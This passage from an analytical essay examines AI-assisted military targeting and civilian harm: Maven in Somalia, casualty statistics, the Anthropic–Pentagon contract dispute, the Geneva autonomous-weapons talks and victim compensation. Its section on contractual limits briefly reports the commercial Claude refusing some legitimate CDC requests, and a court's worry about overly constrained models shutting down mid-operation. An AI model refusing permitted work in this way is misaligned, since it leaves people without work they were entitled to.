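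A military can also follow its own procedures and still miscount civilian deaths. After a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018, Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child. Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that the military acknowledged the deaths in its own investigation but found that staff had followed standard procedures.

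Official and outside counts can also come close. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that American strikes on the Yemeni port of Ras Isa in April 2025 had killed 80 civilians, compared with at least 84 in Airwars' count. For a strike in Sanaa, the official figure of five was higher than Airwars' first estimate of three or four. The Pentagon also accepted 68 deaths at a detention centre. The total of 153 is about two thirds of the 224 or more that Airwars documented for the whole campaign (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). A strike that kills two people on a country road is much easier to miss than one that kills 80 at a port, because it leaves fewer witnesses. Most of the incidents in Somalia were small. The counts were much further apart in the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where the American-led coalition accepted 1,417 civilian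 deaths and Airwars estimates at least 8,300.

When two lists of the dead are independent, statisticians can estimate how many deaths are missing from both. Suppose monitors name 60 people and hospitals name 50, with 30 people on both lists. The monitors found 30 of the hospitals' 50, or 60%. If they found the same share of all the dead, about 100 people died. The two lists together name 80 people, so about 20 are missing from both. This estimate will be too low if the lists tend to miss the same people, such as those in villages with no hospital or phones.

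To produce a reliable count, an agency should send investigators who took no part in planning the strike. They should record each person's name, age and sex, and give a range where witnesses disagree. They should put people whose status they cannot establish in a separate category, because counting them as fighters makes the civilian total too low.

Outsiders now have less official information to check. According to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026), Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By 3 December 2026, it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year.

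### Maven in Somalia

Somalia also provides one of the few attempts to measure what happened to civilians after a military introduced AI. Project Maven reached Baledogle, an air base used by American special forces, in December 2017. On 18 November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published an analysis of the two years before and after that date, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The date comes from a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, and the strikes and deaths come from Airwars' records. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the last row of this table is calculated:

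| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this conclusion but do not show that Maven made things worse.

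Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. That increase could be due to chance. About nine strikes reportedly harmed civilians in the first period and at least 31 in the second. If the risk of a strike harming civilians had stayed the same, a gap that large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

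Better recording may explain some of the increase too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and Airwars later took over and refined its data. If Airwars recorded new strikes more thoroughly, the second period would look worse even if nothing else had changed.

### Looser rules in the same year

The main weakness of the comparison is that President Trump had ended the near-certainty standard in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. His administration also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Bolduc told The Intercept that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" had changed dramatically, and that the command then carried out strikes it would not have made before. Strikes rose from 14 in 2016 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

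The rules had already begun to change under President Obama. In 2016 his administration allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops fighting al-Shabaab, even if the target posed no immediate threat to an American, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*.

Looser rules would probably have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even without AI. The two years before Maven include about 15 months under the stricter rules and nine under the looser ones. Comparing only those nine months with the two years that followed would remove much of the problem, but the nine months contain few strikes.

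The military also keeps secret which strikes used Maven. Suppose it used the software in 30 of the 153 strikes, and that this halved the civilian deaths in them. At the earlier average, those 30 strikes would have killed about 12 civilians without Maven and six with it. Nobody could detect six fewer deaths, or six more, in a total of 79 while the rules were also changing.

The early software's known performance gives little reason to expect a large benefit. According to Manson, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, since engineers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, Shabibi reports. An army is less likely to learn about a new tool's mistakes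 if it tests the tool where mistakes attract the least attention.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The software has changed greatly since 2017, so the early record cannot refute this. However, the Pentagon knows which strikes used Maven and could test the claim by comparing strikes with and without the software, under the same rules and against similar targets, and having the same investigators count the dead.

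### Harm per strike and total harm

The total harm to civilians is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in total. Better software halves the average to 0.2, but the army now carries out 300 strikes and kills 60 civilians, 50% more than before. An army that halves its harm per strike still increases total harm if it more than doubles its strikes.

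The 2025 American campaign in Yemen shows that one campaign can kill fewer civilians per strike than another but more in total. In seven weeks, American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes, and Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths. That is about 0.22 deaths per strike, less than half the figure for Somalia after Maven arrived. But the total was nearly three times Somalia's, and almost equal to the number of civilians killed in the previous 20 years of American strikes in Yemen. The per-strike averages are only roughly comparable, because a "strike" may mean one bomb in one campaign and a series of attacks in another.

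Engineers need to know the civilian harm per strike to judge whether a tool has made attacks safer. People who live in the area need to know the total harm, because it determines their own risk. An agency can hide a rise in deaths by publishing only the harm per strike, but if it publishes only the total, readers may not see that its software has improved.

Additional drone strikes may raise the total number of civilian deaths from strikes and still do less harm overall if they replace something worse. Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh, in *The drawbacks of drones*, note evidence that drones kill fewer civilians than other kinds of military force. If 200 additional strikes kill 20 civilians but replace a ground assault that would have killed 200, they have saved lives. If the alternative was to do nothing, the same strikes must be judged against the attacks they prevent.

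### Do better tools lead to more strikes?

Some critics argue that accurate weapons and faster targeting encourage governments to use force more often. A strike that seems likely to kill few civilians is easier to approve, and software that finds more targets gives commanders more chances to attack.

Some direct evidence suggests that Project Maven has led to more strikes. Its goals include finding more targets and speeding up attacks, and the rise in strikes in Somalia is consistent with those goals. At Barisha, Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander then ordered an attack that might not otherwise have happened. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said computer vision had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, this was the first time the military had publicly linked individual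 strikes to Maven. Moore also said the command had "certainly had more opportunities to target" in the previous 60 to 90 days.

Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military later said two civilians had more likely than not died in one of these strikes. In 2025 the military confirmed one death and sent condolences to the family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Nobody has shown that Maven was responsible for his death, and a strike on an accurately detected building can still harm someone nearby.

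Moore's remark is also weak evidence that the software caused more strikes. The United States was retaliating for a drone attack that had killed three of its soldiers in Jordan, so it would probably have struck more targets anyway.

The history of drone strikes suggests that political decisions matter more than technology. American strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas fell from 122 in 2010 to 48 in 2012, although the drones were no less accurate. In Somalia, the United States carried out 124 strikes in 2025, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined, according to DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). The Biden administration had newer technology than the first Trump administration but carried out far fewer strikes. Strikes increased in 2025 after President Trump again loosened the rules.

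Better targeting tools can remove a practical limit on attacks. Before Israel used the Gospel, its target-finding software, analysts could find only 50 targets a year, which restrained leaders who wanted to attack more. Once software can find that many in a morning, only the rules and the people who apply them restrain those leaders.

### When civilian deaths lead to more attacks

An agency that shows restraint may lose some targets, but killing civilians can also weaken counter-terrorism. Residents angered by a strike may stop telling the authorities where bombs are buried, or may join the group it targeted. Researchers have tested these ideas mainly in wars against insurgents, armed groups that fight a government and often use terrorism.

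The best-known test is *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012). It tracks violence week by week in each of Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. The data come from military reports of about 169,000 insurgent attacks and a separate database of civilian deaths. Aggressive units might both kill more civilians and attract more attacks, so a simple correlation would not show that one causes the other. Condra and Shapiro argue that, after accounting for a district's recent level of violence, chance largely determines whether a stray bullet or fragment hits someone. They therefore compare district-weeks with similar histories of attacks but different numbers of civilian deaths.

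In this comparison, each civilian killed by the American-led coalition predicted 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. A typical incident killed two people, and the average district had about 277,000 residents. Such an incident therefore led to

0.16 × 2 × 2.77 ≈ 0.9

additional attacks on coalition forces the next week. The effect lasted two to five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks tended to fall, although the evidence for this was weaker in the matched comparison.

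The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The same article also uses a regression that relates changes in attacks to earlier changes in deaths, which gives 0.0027 more attacks per 100,000 residents for each civilian killed. By that estimate, the typical incident would cause about 0.015 additional attacks, roughly one-sixtieth of the estimate from the matched comparison. In the regression, the effect appeared mainly in religiously or ethnically mixed districts and not in rural ones, while in the matched comparison it was more than twice as large in Sunni districts as in the country as a whole.

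The attacks likely increased because residents shared less information. The increase appeared in shootings and roadside bombings, which neighbours can often report in advance, but not in rocket and mortar attacks from a distance. Shaver and Shapiro (2021) examined declassified records of tips to coalition forces in Iraq in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*. Tips fell after those forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. This strongly supports the theory because the records measure the information directly.

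The reaction was slower in Afghanistan. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, found that civilian deaths there were followed by more violence over several months, with no clear short-run effect. They interpret this as a sign that the deaths helped insurgents recruit. In a talk reported by RFE/RL, Shapiro estimated that avoiding two civilian casualty incidents would mean one fewer attack in an average Afghan district over the next six weeks, and that avoiding ten in Helmand province would mean six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

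The 2010 paper found no similar reaction in Iraq, but the 2012 article did. The two results may be compatible, since the Iraqi effect was short and the Afghan one built up over months. They still show that an agency should not apply an estimate from one country to another.

However, terror against civilians can suppress resistance, at least for a while. Condra and Shapiro cite research by Jason Lyall on Chechnya, where villages that Russian artillery had shelled at random produced fewer insurgent attacks afterwards. The law forbids such terror even when it works, so the duty to spare civilians does not depend on what these studies find.

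### Drone strikes and terrorism in Pakistan

A strike may kill civilians, but it may also prevent attacks by killing or frightening members of a terrorist group. Johnston and Sarbahi looked for this second effect in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), using weekly data on the seven districts of Pakistan's tribal areas from January 2007 to September 2011. The timing of a strike within a few weeks depended partly on cloud, the availability of drones and officials' work schedules, so they treated it as close to random after allowing for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all the districts in the same week.

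A district suffered 0.88 terrorist attacks in an average week and 0.68 in a week with a drone strike. After adjustments, Johnston and Sarbahi estimate that a strike reduced attacks by about five percentage points and the number of people killed or injured by almost 25. They think the estimated fall in casualties is probably too large. Attacks on tribal elders, whom militants often suspected of helping the authorities, also fell slightly.

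The study found no firm evidence that the benefit lasted beyond the week of the strike. Militants may have stayed indoors while they could hear drones overhead, in which case a government would have to keep striking to keep attacks down. The study also had no data on recruitment, so it cannot test the most common argument against drone strikes, which is that they create new militants.

The timing of strikes can also bias the results. *Killing to Multiply?* points out that the United States may strike because an attack is imminent. Terrorism would then rise after strikes even if they prevented some attacks. This bias would make drones look less effective than they are, so it cannot explain the fall in terrorism that Johnston and Sarbahi found. The opposite bias is also possible, for example if drones strike when militants are gathered for a meeting rather than carrying out attacks.

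Lyall's results from Afghanistan were less favourable. Lyall found that air strikes led to more insurgent attacks on international forces, although the result for drones alone was not statistically clear in five of six tests. Lyall counted attacks on soldiers, whereas Johnston and Sarbahi counted attacks on civilians. A drone campaign might reduce one without changing the other.

More recently, Anouk Rigterink compared drone strikes in Pakistan that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that missed. Luck often decides whether a strike hits or misses, which makes the groups easier to compare. In three of the six months after losing a leader, groups committed between 48% and 70% more attacks than groups whose leader had survived. One likely reason, according to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*, is that new leaders may have less control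 over their members. The later attacks were often on civilian and private targets, which leaders tend to avoid.

This seems to contradict Johnston and Sarbahi, who found fewer attacks in weeks when a leader died, but they measured the week of the strike and Rigterink measured the following months. A group may be too disorganised to attack at first and become more violent once younger men take over. Rigterink's comparison also can't show whether not striking at all would have been better, because every group in it had been attacked.

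Militants can also move. Johnston and Sarbahi found no clear increase in violence within 150 kilometres of the districts that drones had struck, but Gartzke and Walsh argue that drone strikes encourage militants to shift their operations to cities. Karachi is much farther away than 150 kilometres, so a study of the border region would miss attacks that moved there. If militants often shifted to cities, drones made the tribal areas safer partly by shifting attacks onto people in the cities.

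### Days, months and years

Over a few days, sparing bystanders and stopping terrorists can conflict. If the agency waits for the bomb-maker to leave his family, he may escape or deliver a bomb first. The Pakistani results suggest that a strike can disrupt a group immediately, while holding back brings no comparable gain that week.

Suppose killing the bomb-maker at home would prevent two attacks and kill four bystanders, in a district like the average Iraqi one. On the matched estimate from Iraq, the four deaths would cause about 1.8 additional attacks in the next week and more in the weeks after, which would probably cancel the benefit. On the regression estimate, they would cause only 0.03, and the strike would remain worthwhile in security terms. The research therefore supports including additional attacks caused by civilian deaths in a plan, but does not provide a reliable estimate of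 their number.

Protecting civilians and preventing attacks conflict much less when the danger is misidentification. A strike on the taxi driver prevents no attack and leaves the bomb-maker free. It may also lose the agency the help of the driver's relatives and neighbours, who might have known who used the workshop. The only security drawbacks of checking his identity are that it takes time and staff, and that a real target might escape in the meantime. These drawbacks are small when agents can keep watching a suspect, but become large if he is already on his way to an attack.

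Over several years, sparing civilians and weakening a terrorist group are more likely to support each other, because an agency depends on residents for information and the group depends on them for recruits. This is harder to prove because elections, foreign money, rival groups and the conduct of local police also change over that time, and the studies of Iraq and Pakistan follow the effects of an incident for weeks or months at most.

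Somalia shows how hard it is to tell whether strikes reduce terrorism. By early 2020, about three years after the United States had stepped up its strikes, al-Shabaab had carried out nearly 900 attacks on civilians and killed almost 2,000 people, according to The Intercept. The Defense Intelligence Agency still considered the threat high. General Stephen Townsend, then head of Africa Command, told senators that there had been "real and tangible progress". He may have been right that al-Shabaab would have done more harm without the strikes, but nobody can observe what would have happened. To learn more from the next campaign, a government could introduce a new tool or a stricter rule district by district in a random order, and have independent investigators record civilian deaths and terrorist attacks in all the districts for several years.

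## Setting the limits and answering for mistakes

No law requires a government to run such a trial, and most of the numerical limits described so far are also voluntary. How long a safeguard lasts depends largely on who set it and who can change it.

| Source of the limit | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The duty to verify targets in Additional Protocol I | The member states together, though any of them can leave |
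| National law | An act of Congress setting up a civilian-protection centre | The legislature |
| Military policy | The near-certainty standard of 2013 | The president or defence secretary, sometimes in secret |
| Contract | A supplier's ban on using its model in autonomous weapons | The supplier and the customer |
| Training by the developer | A model that refuses certain requests | The developer, in its next model |

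Treaties are the hardest of these to change but also the least specific. Additional Protocol I sets no minimum probability for identifying a target. A state leaving the protocol must give a year's notice, and if it is fighting an armed conflict when the year ends, its duties continue until the conflict is over. A defence secretary can quickly order a minimum probability of 95%, but a successor can cancel it just as quickly. A legislature could make a limit both specific and durable, but secrecy makes it hard for legislators to know which limits a targeting system needs.

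### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over such limits was about a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

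In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

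Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not object to them in principle, but he said current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

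Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon denied wanting to use Claude for either purpose. It objected to a supplier deciding the matter. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If the company had insisted on this, a commander under attack would have had a serious problem. The judge, Rita Lin, noted that Michael was describing an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

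Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

In August Judge Lin struck down one designation, along with the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority considered it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

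Neither ruling is likely to be the last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Judge Lin's decision. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

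The case also showed how weak a contractual limit is. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude, and cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has deployed it. If an officer broke the terms, the company might find out only from the press.

A limit that developers train into a model is firmer because it works without anyone watching, but it can have unexpected effects. The Washington majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic's lack of remote access only partly addresses this worry, because a model can refuse a request without any signal from the company. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, and those tests should include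 requests the model might refuse.

### What the red lines leave out

Shoker and Dorsey argue that company "red lines" set a remarkably low bar. They say that focusing on weapons that act without any human draws attention away from the targeting support systems companies are already helping to build. Amodei's own statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's military uses. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the military reportedly used Claude and Maven to suggest coordinates and rank targets in the Iran campaign. He adds that this does not prove that AI chose every target or that the strikes were unlawful.

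In the bomb-maker's city, a model could put the taxi driver at the top of a list, and an analyst could approve his name in 20 seconds. The agency would not have used an autonomous weapon, because a human made the decision, and it would not have broken the surveillance rule, because the driver is not American. A company could add a third condition, such as half an hour of review for each name. But it would need the customer's records to check compliance, so the condition would do little without an independent inspector.

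Others object to companies setting such limits at all. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. However, he thinks a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that operations depend on. Voters also can't remove a chief executive as they can a government. A company can loosen its rules to win a contract, and a commander who relied on ten suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would struggle to plan operations.

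These are strong reasons for elected legislators to set the limits, but weaker reasons for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the officials who use the software decide what is lawful. The administration that demanded this clause considered its strikes on suspected drug boats lawful, but many outside lawyers disagreed. A supplier's refusal also does very little to limit a government that can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Until a legislature acts, a contractual limit protects people better than no limit, but they cannot count on it lasting.

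### The Geneva conference

States have tried to write firmer rules for autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular types of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (August 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to begin negotiating a new protocol at their November conference. It argued that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

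Support for binding rules was growing. A meeting of government experts in September produced a weakened report, but a record number of states backed negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, Jurist reports. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

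The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the final night. Løvold favours a treaty, but the account is unusually detailed. The majority first gave up its demand for a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. By two in the morning, the draft called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected that phrase and the word "negotiate". By half past three, the phrase had gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

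The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. This mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

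States that want a treaty sooner could write one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could agree on strong rules without Russia or the United States, but the treaty would not bind either country. It might still influence them, since a widely accepted ban can make a weapon harder to buy, sell or defend in public. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out systems like Lavender unless it also covered software that recommends targets to a human.

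### American civilian-protection policy

American policy has changed much faster than international law. In January 2022, after the mistaken strike in Kabul and press investigations of earlier strikes, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan, published that August, called for specialist staff in military commands, better information about civilians, systematic measures to reduce misidentification, and a standard way to record and investigate harm. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commanders and collect lessons from past mistakes. Congress wrote the centre into law in December 2022, and a year later the Pentagon turned much of the plan into a standing instruction.

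The centre's staff fell from roughly 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to Pentagon figures cited by Shoker and Dorsey. Other civilian-protection teams, including Central Command's, also lost people. Hegseth has called safety and legal practices "operational risks", and during the war with Iran he ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers. Lawyers and advisers slow some attacks, so a smaller staff may help commanders reach targets that would otherwise escape, but it also leaves fewer people to notice when a building on the target list has become a school.

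Congress still requires the Pentagon to report on the centre every year, which is how the public learned about the cuts. This requirement preserved some information about civilian protection while the staff who provided it were leaving. A stronger law could also set minimum staffing in proportion to the number of strikes.

### A pause after grave harm

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's part in the strike. He takes the idea from software companies that set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. When a service exceeds it, engineers stop releasing new features until they have found and fixed the cause.

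American law has no such rule. A House committee's defence bill, as it stood in July 2026, would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences planning and target development, but would not require a pause or a public account. The ICRC has recommended retesting or suspending military AI when concerns arise about its reliability or legality.

The main argument against a pause is that the replacement may be worse. Suppose an army carries out ten strikes a day with its software and 5% of them kill a misidentified person. Without the software, it can manage four strikes a day, 10% of which kill the wrong person:

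| Over 14 days | Real targets hit | Misidentified people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Software stays in use | 133 | 7 |
| Pause, with four strikes a day | 50 | 6 |
| Pause, but still ten strikes a day | 126 | 14 |

The pause would spare about one misidentified person and let more than 80 real targets go, at least temporarily. If commanders kept striking at the same rate, the pause would double the number of people killed by mistake. A stop rule should therefore limit the number of strikes as well as the use of the software. The balance would be very different if the incident revealed that the software's real error rate was 30%, but nobody knows the real rate on the first day.

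An enemy could also exploit the rule by inventing casualties or by placing civilians near its fighters. And the software may not be at fault. If a false database entry caused the Minab strike, as the reported findings suggest, suspending Maven without correcting the entry would not have stopped another planner from targeting the school.

A narrower rule would meet most of these objections. It could apply only to planned strikes on the same kind of target, so that soldiers under fire could still use the software. Two credible independent sources could trigger the pause without an admission from the military, since American forces had still not acknowledged responsibility for Minab seven months later. The pause could last 14 days unless the reviewers found a fault. They would need access to the data, the software's output and the approval records. The public account could leave out secret sources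 but should state which check failed.

### Dividing responsibility

An independent review can establish what went wrong, but someone also has to answer for it. Suppose an agency kills the taxi driver after an engineer trained its software on badly labelled records, a manager allowed three minutes for each name, an analyst accepted the score and a commander approved the strike. Each of them contributed to his death, and the law treats them differently:

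| Who | What they control | When the law can hold them responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst or operator | Whether to accept a name or fire | If they knowingly helped attack a civilian; some courts also accept recklessness |
| Commander | The order to attack and the checks before it | For unlawful orders, and for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes they knew or should have known about |
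| Developer | Training data, settings and warnings to users | If they knowingly assisted a crime; lawsuits over faulty military products face high barriers |
| State | The whole system | For any violation of the law of war by its armed forces, whatever the individuals intended |

An honest mistake is usually not a war crime, so perhaps nobody in this example committed one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a further "responsibility gap". The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander did not choose the particular victim, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. The rule that makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes does not help much either, because a machine cannot commit a crime.

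Critics reply that a person still decided to launch the weapon. If commanders cannot predict whom it will attack, launching it among civilians may itself be reckless. This narrows the gap in responsibility but does not close it, because a commander may launch a weapon that tested well and still encounter a rare failure.

When a targeting support system contributes to a mistake, the wrong person may take the blame. An analyst approves each name, so investigators can always hold that analyst responsible, even if the analyst had only three minutes to decide and no access to the evidence. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. An agency can avoid this by naming in advance who answers for the training labels, the threshold, the time allowed for review and the final approval, and by keeping a record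 of each decision.

The state's own responsibility has no such gap, because the state answers for its armed forces as a whole. But if those forces took every feasible precaution and still made a mistake, they may not have broken any rule, and the state may owe the family nothing under the law of war.

### What victims receive

Even when a state has broken the law, victims can rarely make it pay. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's systems, but an American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992. Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States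 agreed to pay the families of 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, about $250,000 per victim, without accepting legal liability.

Families without a government to press their case usually get much less. In October 2015 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. It offered the families $6,000 for each person killed. These were condolence payments, which governments make to express sympathy without admitting that they owe anything.

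A victim's relatives may get no payment. Congress authorised $3 million a year for condolence payments from 2020, but the Pentagon reported making none from that fund in its first year. The relatives of the woman and child killed near El Buur in Somalia in 2018 had received nothing five years later, although the military had admitted the deaths. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon promised to pay the family and decided to punish nobody.

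Victims can also bring claims in European courts, but this option has limits. In 2009 a German colonel called in an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, killing many civilians. Germany paid affected families $5,000 each, and its highest civil court later rejected claims for more. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths but found that its investigation had been adequate.

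A better scheme would let relatives file a claim by phone or through a local aid group, answer them within a fixed time and pay a published amount without requiring proof of fault. An armed group could submit false claims, seize the money or punish people who accept it, so the agency would have to check claims and sometimes pay relatives in another town. The taxi driver's family should also receive a written statement that he was not a terrorist, because otherwise his brother could appear on the next list as the relative of a dead militant.
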